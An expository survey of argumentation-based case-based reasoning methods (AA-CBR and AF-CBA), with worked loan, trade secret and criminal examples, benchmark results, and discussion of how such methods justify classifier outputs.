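A tree may also suggest how to get a different outcome. In an example by Čyras and colleagues, Alice wants to rent out a small room with its own bathroom for over £900 a month. In past cases, a room with its own bathroom did not rent for that much, but a small room with its own bathroom and high-speed internet did. PRO cites the room that did, and OPP replies that Alice's room lacks high-speed internet. Alice can conclude that she should install it.

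### Why the choice of default matters

A past case fits the new one if the new case has all its features, and it is nearest if no other past case that fits has all those features and more. Hugo's case is nearest to Jan's, and Gita's is nearest to Kim's. Čyras and colleagues prove that if there is only one nearest case, AA-CBR predicts that case's outcome, whichever default the user picked. They also prove that the grounded extension contains all the nearest cases, whereas methods that use a fixed number of similar cases may leave some out.

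If the nearest cases disagree, AA-CBR can predict the opposite of its default outcome. Suppose the bank had only two past cases: it approved an applicant whose one feature was a stable job and refused an applicant whose one feature was a limited credit history. Both are nearest to Kim's. If the default is "approve", the refusal attacks it and no case attacks the refusal, so AA-CBR predicts a refusal. If the default is "refuse", the approval likewise defeats it, and AA-CBR predicts an approval. The default loses both times because its defender has to answer every objection, which Čyras and colleagues describe as a burden of proof on the proponent.

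### The cost of leaving out tendencies

The prediction for Kim is hard to accept. She has everything that counted in Hugo's favor and only one of the two things that counted against him. Under Horty's result model, the bank's approval of Hugo forces it to approve her too. AA-CBR sets Hugo's case aside because Kim's income is not low, and relies on Gita's case instead. If Kim reads her dispute tree as Alice read hers, she will conclude that a lower income would get her the card.

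Paulino-Passos and Toni (2021), in *Monotonicity and Noise-Tolerance in Case-Based Reasoning with Abstract Argumentation*, acknowledge this loss of information when they apply AA-CBR to 32 trade secret cases. If a plaintiff won despite some factor for the defendant, the plaintiff should also win without that factor. They restore this principle by replacing each case with copies that keep every possible subset of the factors against the winner. Hugo's case has two features against approval, so it becomes four approved cases, one of which matches Kim's exactly, and she gets her card. But a case with ten opposing factors becomes 1,024 cases, and they say they do not offer this as a scalable solution. The method also requires the tendencies that AA-CBR was meant to do without.

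Čyras and colleagues leave tendencies out because they want a general method. In their view, legal reasoning has characteristics, such as finer-grained factors and background knowledge, that other problems may not share. Their main example shows how a feature can lack a fixed side. Bob wants to know whether his spare room would rent for between £800 and £900 a month, so past rooms that rented for less or more than that count against him. A private bathroom presumably raises the rent, which helps Bob if the room would otherwise fall below the range and hurts him if it would otherwise be near the top. Leaving tendencies out is much less useful in lending, where more income rarely counts against anyone.

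### When a predicted decision changes the next one

A method that treats its case base as law should not change its mind when a court decides a case exactly as the method predicted. Paulino-Passos and Toni prove that AA-CBR can do so. Their example has "not guilty" as the default and four past cases:

- homicide: guilty;
- homicide in self-defence: not guilty;
- defamation: guilty;
- defamation by a true allegation: not guilty.

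One new defendant killed in self-defence and defamed somebody. AA-CBR predicts "guilty", because the defendant has no defence to the charge of defamation. A second defendant did the same, but what they said was true. AA-CBR predicts "not guilty", because this defendant has a defence to both charges.

Suppose a court convicts the first defendant, as predicted, and this conviction joins the case base. It has the opposite outcome to the acquittal for self-defence and more features, so it attacks that acquittal. The acquittal then no longer counters the charge of homicide against the second defendant, and the prediction becomes "guilty". The true allegation should have removed the only reason for the first conviction, but AA-CBR does not record reasons.

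AA-CBR lacks cautious monotonicity, the property that adding a case with its predicted outcome to the case base leaves all other predictions unchanged. Using the trade secret data, Paulino-Passos and Toni construct two new cases that differ only in that the second plaintiff had also disclosed the secret to outsiders. AA-CBR predicts that the first plaintiff wins and the second loses. But if the first case is decided as predicted and added to the case base, AA-CBR predicts that the second plaintiff wins too. A lawyer could therefore change the outcome of the second case by choosing the order of the hearings.

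Their remedy adds past cases in order, from the least specific to the most specific, and keeps a case only if the cases already added would have predicted the opposite outcome. Those cases would have predicted the first conviction correctly, so it is left out and cannot affect the second defendant. When two identical cases have opposite outcomes, the rule keeps only one, because the cases already added predict the other correctly. The rule also removes cases with no chain of attacks leading to the default, which Paulino-Passos and Toni call spikes. Ines's case is a spike, and deleting it would never change a prediction.

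### Finding usable features

Real data have many features, and AA-CBR cannot distinguish the important ones from the rest. In *Data-Empowered Argumentation for Dialectically Explainable Predictions*, Cocarascu, Stylianou and colleagues (2020) therefore selected features with an autoencoder, a neural network that learns to compress its input and reconstruct it. Their data were 8,124 descriptions of edible and poisonous mushrooms with 126 yes-or-no features. The autoencoder gave each feature a weight, and they kept the 22 or 30 with the highest weights.

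With 22 features, AA-CBR reached an F1 score of 0.958. F1 combines the share of a classifier's positive answers that are right with the share of actual positives it finds, and 1 is perfect. An ordinary neural network scored 0.87. In a further test with 6,000 training examples, AA-CBR scored 0.976 and decision trees 0.762. This margin is weak evidence about decision trees in general, because the trees had to use the features the autoencoder had picked. They also did better with 5,000 training examples (0.826) than with 6,000, which suggests the baseline was unstable. Decision trees did better than AA-CBR, by 99% to 94%, at telling people from other objects in photographs already labelled with features by hand.

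Cocarascu and colleagues made "edible" the default for mushrooms because it gave the best scores. Given the burden of proof, it is also a more careful default than "poisonous", since a single relevant poisonous mushroom that no other case counters is enough for the prediction "poisonous".

Numbers such as age need a cut-off to become yes-or-no features. Paulino-Passos and Toni (2023), in *Technical Report on the Learning of Case Relevance in Case-Based Reasoning*, take the cut-offs from a decision tree trained on the same data, so that "aged 21 or under" becomes a feature. They tested this on COMPAS, a dataset of 6,172 American defendants, by predicting who would reoffend within two years. AA-CBR was right 66.3% of the time and decision trees 67.5%, but the AA-CBR models had about 91% fewer nodes on average.

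Many defendants had identical features but opposite outcomes. When Paulino-Passos and Toni left these conflicts in the data, AA-CBR averaged 49.1% across its settings, and their cautious 2021 version reached 52.3%. Giving each set of features its most common outcome raised both to about 64%, a larger gain than the cautious version had achieved on its own.

### Preferences and supporting cases

A user may know that some features matter more than others. *Preference-Based Abstract Argumentation for Case-Based Reasoning* (Gould, Paulino-Passos and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which the default is that a patient is in poor health. One past patient exercised, ate well and was healthy. Another slept well and was healthy, and a third had an infection and was in poor health. A new patient exercises and eats well but has an infection. AA-CBR predicts good health, because the infected past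 patient's case has the same outcome as the default and has nothing to attack.

A clinician might want infection and sleep to count for more than exercise and diet. Comparing cases first on the important features and then on the others corrects this prediction but makes another one wrong. The case with exercise and good diet now comes between the default and the case with good sleep, so the good-sleep case can no longer attack the default. A patient who sleeps well and exercises but does not eat well is then predicted to have "poor health", although both features appear only in healthy patients. The 2024 method avoids this by keeping the comparisons separate and recording which one produces each attack before it looks for the closest attacker. Gould, Paulino-Passos and colleagues report that it outperformed other interpretable methods on data from a clinical trial of patients with brain tumours.

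*Supported Abstract Argumentation for Case-Based Reasoning* (Gould, de Olim Gaul and Toni, 2025) uses spikes instead of deleting them. A case can support a simpler one with the same outcome, and it then also counts as attacking whatever the simpler case attacks. Suppose Leo has all of Hugo's features, plus late payments. Under plain AA-CBR, Hugo's case defeats Gita's, Ines's case has no effect, and Leo gets his card despite the late payments. With supports, Ines's case supports Gita's and so attacks the default. No case counters this attack, so the prediction changes to a refusal.

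They prove that no spikes remain if the default is the least specific case. The prediction in their own example, about healthy diets, reverses in the same way, and they prefer the new prediction because more of the evidence favours it. They did not measure whether supports make predictions more accurate, but a test on images measured this.

### Disputes about images

de Olim Gaul, Gould and colleagues (2025), in *Object-Centric Case-Based Reasoning via Argumentation*, classify computer-generated pictures of cubes, spheres and cylinders. A hidden rule defines each class. One class, for instance, consists of the pictures with a large cube and a large cylinder. The training pictures contain a trap, because all the large cubes in that class are grey, while in the test pictures they can have any colour.

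A neural network first splits each picture into objects and labels their shape, size, colour and material. The system combines these labels into features such as "small metal cube" and can count how often each occurs. It then groups similar pictures and uses a few hundred typical ones as the case base, because the running time of AA-CBR can grow cubically with the number of cases. AA-CBR can choose between only two outcomes, so a chain of disputes separates one class at a time from the rest.

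The table shows the average accuracy over five runs, in per cent. The validation pictures contain the same trap as the training pictures.

| Method | Three classes, validation | Three classes, test | Six classes, test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard image network (ResNet18) | 59.0 | 48.7 | 29.4 |
| Object labels, then a neural network | 55.0 | 53.0 | 58.3 |
| Object labels, then learned argumentation rules | 66.9 | 68.8 | 15.8 |
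| Object labels, then AA-CBR | 75.6 | 75.1 | 62.9 |
| Neuro-symbolic concept learner | 98.9 | 82.4 | 91.3 |

AA-CBR's accuracy barely fell when the trap was absent, while the concept learner's fell by 16 points. The concept learner was still more accurate on every test, by 28 points with six classes. De Olim Gaul and colleagues suggest that the concept learner benefits from using the full training set and from training all its parts together.

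They also removed parts of their system one at a time on the three-class task. Without combined features, accuracy fell from 75.1% to 54.7%, so most of the gain came from preparing the cases well. Without supports, it fell only to 74.3%, a drop within the variation between runs. The best settings they found for the seven disputes in their two systems used supports in only one.

### Cases that nobody has turned into features

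All these versions need a list of features for every past case. *Argumentative Reasoning with Language Models on Non-factorized Case Bases*, from December 2025, leaves past cases as ordinary text and lists features only for the new case. A language model reads each past case separately and checks whether the new case's features cover everything in it. If they do, the model picks out which of those features the past case has. A conventional program then runs AA-CBR on the results. The past cases can stay private, because the model reading a case gives no response if the new case's features do not cover it.

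The test used ten features of credit card applicants, five good and five bad. A language model wrote a short story for nearly every possible combination of features. The researchers built 50 test sets, each with ten of these stories as past cases and five new applicants with six to ten features. Past applicants with only good features got a card and those with only bad ones did not, but all other outcomes were random. The correct answer for each new applicant was AA-CBR's prediction from the true features.

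For comparison, the researchers put all the cases into a single prompt and asked for the outcome, with or without instructions on how to conduct the dispute. The table gives GPT-4o's accuracy in per cent, first with "refuse" as the default and then with "approve".

| Method | 6 features | 8 features | 10 features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single prompt | 54 / 60 | 46 / 62 | 18 / 80 |
| Single prompt with instructions | 64 / 54 | 52 / 48 | 28 / 44 |
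| One reader per case, then AA-CBR | 24 / 46 | 74 / 66 | 98 / 96 |

Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite showed a similar pattern. The researchers conclude that symbolic reasoning matters more as the number of features grows, but part of the improvement may come from the test's design. The models answered "yes" too often when asked whether the new applicant's features covered a past case. That answer is always right for an applicant with all ten features, who covers every past case. An applicant with six features covers only about one in sixteen, and each case wrongly included can attack the default. Both models are also far behind today's best, so their low scores may be a poor guide to how a current model would do on the same task.

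With the single prompts, the models instead sometimes decided by counting good and bad features, even when told to ignore whether a feature was good or bad. This counted as an error because the correct answer came from AA-CBR, under which Kim would be refused a card for not having a low income.

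## A game that justifies a given outcome: AF-CBA on a trade secret case

AA-CBR works out an outcome for each new case. *A top-level model of case-based argumentation for explanation* presents a game in which a classifier has already supplied the outcome, and the proponent (PRO) must defend it with cases from the training data. Peters, Bex and Prakken call this method AF-CBA in *Model- and data-agnostic justifications with A Fortiori Case-Based Argumentation*. If PRO loses, the classifier's output has no justification of this kind, but the players do not propose a different output.

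Prakken published a first version alone in 2020. The 2022 paper with Ratsma revised it and added tests. AF-CBA takes over from AA-CBR the idea that a winning strategy in the grounded game can serve as an explanation, but it also uses the tendencies that AA-CBR leaves out. Its moves come from HYPO and CATO, and so does the running example, a trade secret dispute with six factors and two precedents:

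| Factor | Favours | *c₁* | *c₂* | *F₁* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defendant deceived the plaintiff | plaintiff | yes | | |
| Defendant bribed the plaintiff's employee | plaintiff | | yes | yes |
| Plaintiff took security measures | plaintiff | yes | | yes |
| Information was obtainable elsewhere | defendant | yes | yes | |
| Others could reverse-engineer the product | defendant | | | yes |
| Plaintiff disclosed the secret to outsiders | defendant | yes | yes | yes |
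| Winner | | plaintiff | defendant | plaintiff, says the classifier |

The focus case *f* consists of the facts *F₁* and the outcome "plaintiff". Neither precedent forces an outcome for *F₁*. The plaintiff in *c₁* was helped by a deception and by the absence of reverse engineering. The defendant in *c₂* was helped by the information being obtainable elsewhere and by the plaintiff's lack of security measures.

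### Which differences count

For any case *c*, let pro(*c*) be the set of its factors that favour the outcome of *c*, and con(*c*) the set of its factors that favour the opposite outcome. Disclosure to outsiders belongs to con(*c₁*), because the plaintiff won *c₁*, and to pro(*c₂*), because the defendant won *c₂*.

Prakken and Ratsma write *D*(*c*, *f*) for the set of relevant differences between a precedent *c* and the focus case *f*. With *A* \ *B* for the members of *A* that are not in *B*, the definition is:

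- if *c* and *f* have the same outcome, *D*(*c*, *f*) = (pro(*c*) \ pro(*f*)) ∪ (con(*f*) \ con(*c*));
- if they have opposite outcomes, *D*(*c*, *f*) = (pro(*c*) \ con(*f*)) ∪ (pro(*f*) \ con(*c*)).

The first line applies to *c₁*. Deception helped the plaintiff in *c₁* but is absent from *F₁*, and *F₁* has reverse engineering, which *c₁* lacks. So *D*(*c₁*, *f*) = {deceived, reverse-engineerable}. The cases also differ in that *F₁* has a bribe and information that was not obtainable elsewhere. Both help the plaintiff, so they are not relevant differences, but PRO will need them later.

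The second line applies to *c₂* and gives *D*(*c₂*, *f*) = {obtainable elsewhere, security measures}. The formula looks different only because pro and con depend on each case's outcome. In both lines, the set contains the differences that weaken the argument that *F₁* should have the same outcome as the precedent. The defendant's position is weaker in *F₁* than in *c₂* because in *F₁* the information was not obtainable elsewhere and the plaintiff took security measures.

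Prakken and Ratsma prove that when two precedents have opposite outcomes and each has some relevant difference from the focus case, neither set of differences contains the other. The two sets cannot share any factors, because a precedent that the plaintiff won can differ only in plaintiff's factors that *F₁* lacks and defendant's factors that *F₁* has. A precedent that the defendant won can differ only in defendant's factors that *F₁* lacks and plaintiff's factors that *F₁* has.

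This result determines which precedents attack each other. A precedent attacks another with the opposite outcome unless the other's relevant differences are a strict subset of its own. Since *D*(*c₁*, *f*) and *D*(*c₂*, *f*) share no members, *c₁* and *c₂* attack each other, as Ali's and Bea's loan applications did. Under the rules of the grounded game, PRO cannot answer *c₂* with a third case that the plaintiff won, because *c₂* would attack that case back unless it forced the outcome, and PRO would have had to open with a case that did.

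### The moves

PRO opens by citing a precedent with the outcome to be justified. The precedent must be citable, meaning it shares at least one factor for that outcome with the focus case. In the example, *c₁* is citable because both plaintiffs took security measures.

The precedent PRO opens with must also be a best precedent, so no other precedent with the same outcome may have a strict subset of its relevant differences. Suppose the plaintiff had also won a case just like *c₁* except that nobody had disclosed the secret to outsiders. *F₁* would differ from that case in the disclosure, the deception and the reverse engineering. PRO could then open with *c₁* but not with the other case.

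The table lists the remaining moves. OPP uses the first three to attack the citation, and PRO uses the other five to reply.

| Move | Claim | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| MissingPro | The focus case lacks factors that helped the winner of the precedent. | Nobody deceived the plaintiff. |
| NewCon | The focus case has factors against the outcome that the precedent lacked. | Others could reverse-engineer the product. |
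| Counterexample | Another precedent had the opposite outcome. | The defendant won *c₂*. |
| pSubstitutes, against MissingPro | A new factor for the outcome takes the place of the missing one. | The defendant bribed an employee, which is also a questionable way to get a secret. |
| cCancels, against MissingPro | A factor against the outcome is missing as well, which makes up for the loss. | The information was not obtainable elsewhere, which makes up for the lack of deception. |
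| cSubstitutes, against NewCon | The new factor against the outcome is like one that the precedent already had. | The information in *c₁* was obtainable elsewhere, so it was available to others there too. |
| pCancels, against NewCon | A new factor for the outcome outweighs the new one against it. | The bribe outweighs the possibility of reverse engineering. |
| Transformed, against a counterexample | The replies to the other attacks turn the cited precedent into one that forces the outcome. | *c₁* becomes a case with the same facts as *F₁*. |

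The first letter of each downplaying move shows whether PRO relies on a factor for the outcome (p) or against it (c). The moves extend CATO's ways of downplaying a difference, though Prakken and Ratsma note that cSubstitutes and cCancels have no counterpart in CATO. When several factors are missing, PRO can replace some and cancel the others in a single move. It can do the same with several new factors against the outcome.

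PRO can make a downplaying move only if somebody has accepted the substitution or cancellation behind it. Prakken and Ratsma collect the accepted ones in a set called *sc* and leave its contents open. They call their model "top-level" because it can use the claim that a bribe can stand in for a deception without containing an argument for it. Later work adds such arguments. For the two substitutions in the example, Prakken and Ratsma rely on CATO's factor hierarchy.

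### Playing the game for the plaintiff

PRO cites *c₁*. OPP has three possible attacks, and a winning strategy needs a reply to each:

| OPP's attack | PRO's reply |
|---|---|
| MissingPro: nobody deceived this plaintiff. | pSubstitutes: the bribe replaces the deception. |
| NewCon: others could reverse-engineer this product. | cSubstitutes: reverse engineering replaces "obtainable elsewhere". |
| Counterexample: the defendant won *c₂*. | Transformed: with both substitutions, *c₁* forces a win for the plaintiff. |

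Each branch ends there, after three moves including the opening. Nothing in the framework attacks a downplaying move or a Transformed move, so OPP has no reply. A real defendant would probably argue that bribing an employee is less serious than deceiving the plaintiff, or that reverse engineering takes skill and looking something up does not. OPP cannot make either argument, so anyone who doubts a substitution has to keep it out of *sc* before the game starts.

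PRO's answer to *c₂* also differs from what a lawyer would say. In HYPO's third step, the side that opened the argument distinguishes the counterexample. A lawyer could do that here by pointing out that the plaintiff in *c₂* had taken no security measures. PRO cannot, because the rules allow MissingPro and NewCon only against precedents with the outcome that PRO is defending. The set *D*(*c₂*, *f*) helps determine which precedents attack each other, but no player ever mentions its contents.

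### Turning the precedent into one that forces the outcome

The Transformed move depends on treating each downplaying move as an instruction for rewriting the precedent. For *c₁* the rewriting has two steps:

1. The original *c₁* has deception and security measures for the plaintiff, and "obtainable elsewhere" and disclosure for the defendant. The first substitution replaces the deception with the bribe.
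2. The second substitution replaces "obtainable elsewhere" with reverse engineering.

The rewritten precedent, *c₁′*, has exactly the same facts as *F₁*: a bribe and security measures for the plaintiff, and reverse engineering and disclosure for the defendant. If a court had decided such a case for the plaintiff, that decision would force the same outcome for *F₁*. No relevant differences remain between the two, so *c₂* cannot attack *c₁′*, and PRO can use *c₁′* to answer *c₂*.

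No court decided *c₁′*. PRO has shown that *c₁* settles the dispute if a bribe is treated like a deception and reverse engineering is treated like information being obtainable elsewhere. The user still has to decide whether to accept both conditions.

Of the two cancellation moves, cCancels removes the missing factors on both sides from the precedent, and pCancels adds the new factors on both sides. If PRO uses these moves instead of the substitutions, cCancels first removes the deception and "obtainable elsewhere" from *c₁*, which leaves security measures and disclosure. Then pCancels adds the bribe and the reverse engineering, and the result is again *c₁′*.

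The assumptions, however, are different. PRO now claims that the information being hard to find helps a plaintiff's case as much as the defendant lying to get it, and that bribery outweighs reverse engineering. A user could easily accept the two substitutions and reject both of these claims, or accept one of each. PRO can also combine a substitution in one branch with a cancellation in the other, which makes four ways to win with *c₁*, and the rules do not rank them. If a program shows only one of the four, its user can examine only the assumptions behind that one.

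### Why the proponent always wins

Prakken and Ratsma call a framework explanation-complete if every MissingPro and NewCon move in it has at least one downplaying move against it. They prove that in such a framework, PRO has a winning strategy from any best citable precedent, as long as a citable precedent exists.

The proof considers each way OPP can attack the opening citation: a MissingPro move, a NewCon move or a counterexample. Completeness guarantees an answer to the first two, and nothing attacks those answers. Together, the answers remove all relevant differences between the precedent and the focus case, so a Transformed move is available against every counterexample. Nothing attacks this move either.

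The theorem holds for every output that has a citable precedent, whether or not the classifier was right. A precedent needs to share only one favourable factor with the case to be citable, which Van Woerkom and colleagues call a quite weak requirement.

It can still fail in a very small case base. Suppose the classifier outputs "plaintiff" for a dispute with the same facts as *c₂*. The only factor for the plaintiff is the bribe. The plaintiff won in only one precedent, *c₁*, which has no bribe, so PRO has nothing to cite and cannot begin. If the framework is complete, adding one past case in which there was a bribe and the plaintiff won would give PRO a winning strategy.

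What a win means depends on which outcomes the precedents force. In the 2020 version of *A top-level model of case-based argumentation for explanation*, Prakken distinguishes three situations.

**The classifier's outcome is forced.** Suppose the defendant deceived the plaintiff, who had taken security measures but had also disclosed the secret to outsiders. If the classifier outputs "plaintiff", PRO cites *c₁*, and OPP has no relevant differences to point out. OPP cannot cite *c₂* either, because *c₂* has relevant differences and so does not attack *c₁*. The game ends after one move, and the user has no substitutions or cancellations to accept.

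When neither outcome is forced, as in *F₁*, every branch of a winning strategy has three moves, and PRO's replies turn the cited precedent into one that forces the classifier's outcome. The user learns what would have to be true for the precedent to settle the case.

**The opposite outcome is forced.** Let *F₂* be a dispute in which the defendant deceived the plaintiff and bribed an employee. The plaintiff had taken security measures, the information was obtainable elsewhere, and the plaintiff had disclosed the secret. The classifier outputs "defendant", but *c₁* forces a win for the plaintiff because *F₂* adds only the bribe to the facts of *c₁*.

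PRO can still win by citing *c₂*, which shares both of the defendant's factors. OPP plays NewCon, because the plaintiff in *c₂* could point to neither deception nor security measures. *F₂* has no new factor for the defendant that could outweigh these two, and the bribe, the only factor against the defendant in *c₂*, is still present. PRO therefore replies with an empty downplaying move, which offers no factors to make up for the difference and so amounts to claiming that the deception and the security measures do not matter.

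The empty move turns *c₂* into a case with the facts of *F₂* and a win for the defendant, and PRO uses this case to answer OPP's citation of *c₁*. But the rewritten *c₂* is at least as strong for the plaintiff as *c₁*, so a case base that contains both is inconsistent.

Prakken and Ratsma allow empty moves because without them PRO could not always win when the precedents force the opposite outcome. They admit that the resulting justification is weak, but consider it useful because it shows the user that nobody can justify this output without contradicting an earlier decision.

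PRO sometimes needs an empty move even when neither outcome is forced. Suppose a new case has the facts of *c₁* without the security measures, and the classifier outputs "plaintiff". The missing security measures are the only difference from *c₁*, so no other difference can make up for their absence. PRO can only say that the plaintiff in *c₁* would have won without them, which may well be true but isn't supported by either precedent.

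A fourth possibility, in an inconsistent case base, is that the precedents force both outcomes at once, as they did for Fay's loan application.

### Defending the opposite output

We can test the theorem on *F₁* by changing the classifier's output to "defendant" and keeping the facts the same. PRO now has to defend the outcome that OPP previously argued for.

The relevant differences stay the same, because they depend only on the precedent and the facts. PRO opens with *c₂*, which is citable because the plaintiffs in both cases disclosed the secret. OPP's attacks and PRO's replies are now:

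| OPP's attack | PRO's reply |
|---|---|
| MissingPro: the information was not obtainable elsewhere. | pSubstitutes: reverse engineering replaces "obtainable elsewhere". |
| NewCon: this plaintiff took security measures. | pCancels: the possibility of reverse engineering outweighs them. |
| Counterexample: the plaintiff won *c₁*. | Transformed: with both replies, *c₂* forces a win for the defendant. |

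The first reply replaces "obtainable elsewhere" in *c₂* with reverse engineering, and the second adds the security measures. The rewritten precedent has exactly the facts of *F₁*, and the defendant wins. PRO has a winning strategy again, so the same two precedents can justify either output for the same facts.

However, the two justifications are not equally good. Both require the user to accept that reverse engineering is comparable to information being obtainable elsewhere. To justify "plaintiff", the user must also accept that a bribe is comparable to a deception, while to justify "defendant", the user must also accept that the possibility of reverse engineering outweighs security measures.

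The defence of "defendant" also uses reverse engineering twice, once to replace a missing factor and once to outweigh a new one. Reverse engineering is the only defendant's factor in *F₁* that *c₂* lacks, so PRO's only alternative is to play an empty move in one of the branches. The rules permit the double use because they apply to each branch separately. A judge might object that a single weakness in the plaintiff's case cannot make up for two differences. This objection does not apply to the plaintiff's two substitutions, which use different factors.

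None of this affects who wins. PRO wins both the game for "plaintiff" and the game for "defendant", so a program that reported only the winner would give the same output for both.

### Judging a justification by its assumptions

If every output with a citable precedent has a winning strategy, then having one is no evidence that an output is correct. Prakken and Ratsma do not claim that it is. They think the method is valuable because it exposes the assumptions behind a defence of the output, and a user who rejects those assumptions also rejects that defence.

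On this view, a good justification is one whose assumptions a knowledgeable person would accept. The best kind needs no downplaying. Prakken and Ratsma regard an empty move as the weakest form of reply and prefer precedents that PRO can defend without one. A justification that contradicts an earlier decision should make the user suspicious of the classifier or of that decision. The formal model does not rank defences that need only ordinary substitutions and cancellations, so the user has to know something about trade secrets to choose between them.

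The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin objects to explaining black boxes with a second model. If the second model were as accurate as the black box, she argues, nobody would need the black box. If it is less accurate, it may lead people away from correct predictions. She concludes that high-stakes decisions call for models that people can interpret directly.

Prakken and Ratsma answer that their game makes no predictions of its own that could compete with the classifier's. The guaranteed win supports this reply, because a game that can defend almost any output is not a rival classifier. Some of the worry remains, though, because a user who sees a tidy defence of a wrong output, with every objection answered, may trust that output more. The 2022 paper did not test the method on users, so it does not show whether people do look at the assumptions. Prakken and Ratsma grant that Rudin's alternative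 may turn out better and say that the only way to find out is to build and test both kinds of system.

For the method to help, the contents of *sc* must also be open to dispute. If *sc* contains every possible substitution and cancellation, as in Prakken and Ratsma's example and tests, the framework is always complete and PRO never loses for lack of a reply. With a stricter *sc*, PRO can lose. If an expert struck out all empty moves and the claim that reverse engineering outweighs security measures, PRO could no longer defend "defendant" for *F₁* but could still defend "plaintiff". The game would then separate the two outputs because of the expert's judgement about security measures.

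### AA-CBR on the same dispute

The information was obtainable elsewhere in both *c₁* and *c₂* but not in *F₁*, so in AA-CBR the new case removes both precedents from the dispute. Only the default remains, and AA-CBR predicts that outcome, whether it is "plaintiff" or "defendant".

To compare the explanations, Prakken and Ratsma assume that AA-CBR must also explain the given outcome, "plaintiff". If the default is "plaintiff", PRO opens with the default case, OPP cites *c₂*, and PRO replies with *F₁* itself, which lacks one of the features of *c₂*. If the default is "defendant", the explanation consists only of *F₁* with the outcome "plaintiff" and contains no precedent.

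Prakken and Ratsma consider their tree more contrastive, meaning that it also addresses why the defendant should not win. They say that *c₂* appears in their explanation and not in AA-CBR's, but this is true only for the second default. AA-CBR leaves out *c₁* under both defaults, although it is the only precedent that a plaintiff won and therefore the obvious one to cite for this outcome.

AA-CBR drops *c₁* because the new case lacks some of its features, the same reason it set Hugo's case aside for Kim. AF-CBA can keep *c₁* because someone has specified that a bribe and a deception both favour the plaintiff, and because *sc* adds the claim that one can replace the other.

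Tendencies also reveal more contradictions in the data. Čyras and colleagues treat two past cases as conflicting only if their features are identical, so their approach would miss a pair like Ali and Eli. Prakken and Ratsma consider it an advantage that AF-CBA detects such pairs, since a user may want to know that the training data contain them.

PRO is also guaranteed to win when AA-CBR is used to explain a given outcome in the way just described, unless some past case has exactly the same features as the new one and the opposite outcome. But AA-CBR is usually used to make a prediction, which can differ from a classifier's output. The original AF-CBA could only justify the outcome it was given, though Peters, Bex and Prakken (2026) have since turned it into a classifier that can reach a different one.

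### Justification as a looser kind of forcing

Van Woerkom and colleagues show that the result of the game can be stated without players or moves. They work with the version for ordered values, in which a single kind of move, compensation, does the work of the substitutions and cancellations. For a precedent *p* and a focus case *f* with the same outcome, let *W*(*p*, *f*) be the values on which *f* is worse for that outcome than *p*, and *B*(*p*, *f*) all its other values. Write *p* ⪯ *f* if *p* forces the outcome of *f*. Then *p* justifies the outcome of *f*, written *p* ⊑ *f*, if and only if

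*p* ⪯ *f*, or *B*(*p*, *f*) compensates for *W*(*p*, *f*).

They prove that PRO has a winning strategy that starts with *p* exactly when *p* ⊑ *f*. Finding out who wins only requires comparing the cited precedent with the focus case and checking whether the compensation is on the accepted list.

Counterexamples do not appear in this condition, so they never change the result, and the same is true of the factor version. If PRO can answer MissingPro and NewCon, the Transformed move answers every counterexample. PRO would still win the game for the plaintiff in *F₁* if the file contained a hundred more cases like *c₂*, though a lawyer with one precedent in favour and 101 against would be much less confident. The tree would have a hundred more branches, all with the same reply.

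Van Woerkom and colleagues use the equivalence to define justification more generally. They call a relation between cases a justification relation if it includes every pair in which the first case forces the outcome of the second. The strictest such relation is forcing itself, which justifies only outcomes that are already forced. The most permissive accepts every compensation, so any best citable precedent justifies the outcome. Prakken and Ratsma's example and tests use this most permissive relation. Useful relations presumably lie between the two.

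In their example of the two convicts, the case of the 45-year-old with four prior offences does not force "high risk" for the 50-year-old with five. A justification relation may still connect the two cases if whoever defines it thinks the extra offence matters more than the five-year age difference.

The general definition also fixes a weakness in compensation. The two sets *W* and *B* contain only values of the focus case, so a rule about compensation cannot depend on the precedent's values. Suppose an analyst considers a five-year age difference negligible and therefore lets five prior offences compensate for an age of 50 when the precedent concerns a man of 45. The same rule then applies when the precedent concerns a man of 20, who is thirty years younger. A justification relation compares whole cases, so it can accept the first comparison and reject the second.

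The analyst may want to impose further conditions. Van Woerkom and colleagues consider requiring that if a set of values compensates for a difference, any larger set containing it does too. They also consider requiring that if one set compensates for one difference and a second set for another, the two sets together compensate for both. They derive this second condition from the combined moves in the factor version. The two sets can be the same, so under this condition a single factor that compensates for each of two differences also compensates for both at once. The defence of "defendant" in *F₁* used reverse engineering in this way.

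Van Woerkom and colleagues end their slides by asking whether "justification" is the right word and how a justification differs from an explanation. Their paper warns that a justification can easily become a rationalisation if it does not reflect the real reasons behind the decision. To avoid this, they say, whoever sets up the relations must make them faithful to the classifier's rationale. This is difficult with AF-CBA, because people use it when they cannot inspect the classifier.

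## Mushrooms, phone customers and student admissions: the first tests on ordinary data

In the trade secret example, each factor is either present or absent. Most data tables also contain numbers and categories with several values, so *A top-level model of case-based argumentation for explanation* includes a second version of the game for these features, called dimensions. Prakken and Ratsma tested this version in 2022 on data about mushrooms, phone customers and students.

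### One attack and one reply

A single value of a dimension often favours neither side. Telling ten outsiders a secret is better for the plaintiff than telling 20 and worse than telling five. The players therefore argue only about whether the focus case is better or worse than the precedent, and two moves replace all those for distinguishing and downplaying factors:

- **Worse**(*c*, *x*): on the values in *x*, the focus case is worse for the outcome than the precedent *c*.
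- **Compensates**(*y*, *x*, *c*): the values in *y*, on which the focus case is better than *c*, make up for those in *x*.

Write *v* ≺ₛ *w* if *w* favours outcome *s* strictly more than *v* does. For a focus case *f* and a precedent *c*, both with outcome *s*,

*x* = {(*d*, *f*(*d*)) : *f*(*d*) ≺ₛ *c*(*d*)} and *y* ⊆ {(*d*, *f*(*d*)) : *c*(*d*) ≺ₛ *f*(*d*)}.

OPP must list every value on which the focus case is worse. PRO may choose any of the better values, or none. The rest of the game stays the same, except that a precedent is now citable if the focus case is at least as good for the outcome on a single dimension.

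In the trade secret dispute, two of the six factors now become dimensions with several values:

| Dimension | *c₁*, won by the plaintiff | *F₁* | For the plaintiff, *F₁* is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deception | yes | no | worse |
| Bribe | no | yes | better |
| Security measures | restricted entry by visitors | controlled access to premises | worse |
| Obtainable elsewhere | yes | no | better |
| Reverse-engineerable | no | yes | worse |
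| Outsiders told | 20 | 10 | better |

The factor version treated the two cases as equal on security measures and disclosure. With dimensions, the weaker security measures become a third relevant difference, and PRO can cite the smaller number of outsiders in reply. OPP plays Worse with the three worse values, and PRO can respond with any selection of the three better ones. The paper lists only the bribe and the number of outsiders for PRO, but under its own definition PRO can also use the fact that the information was not obtainable elsewhere.

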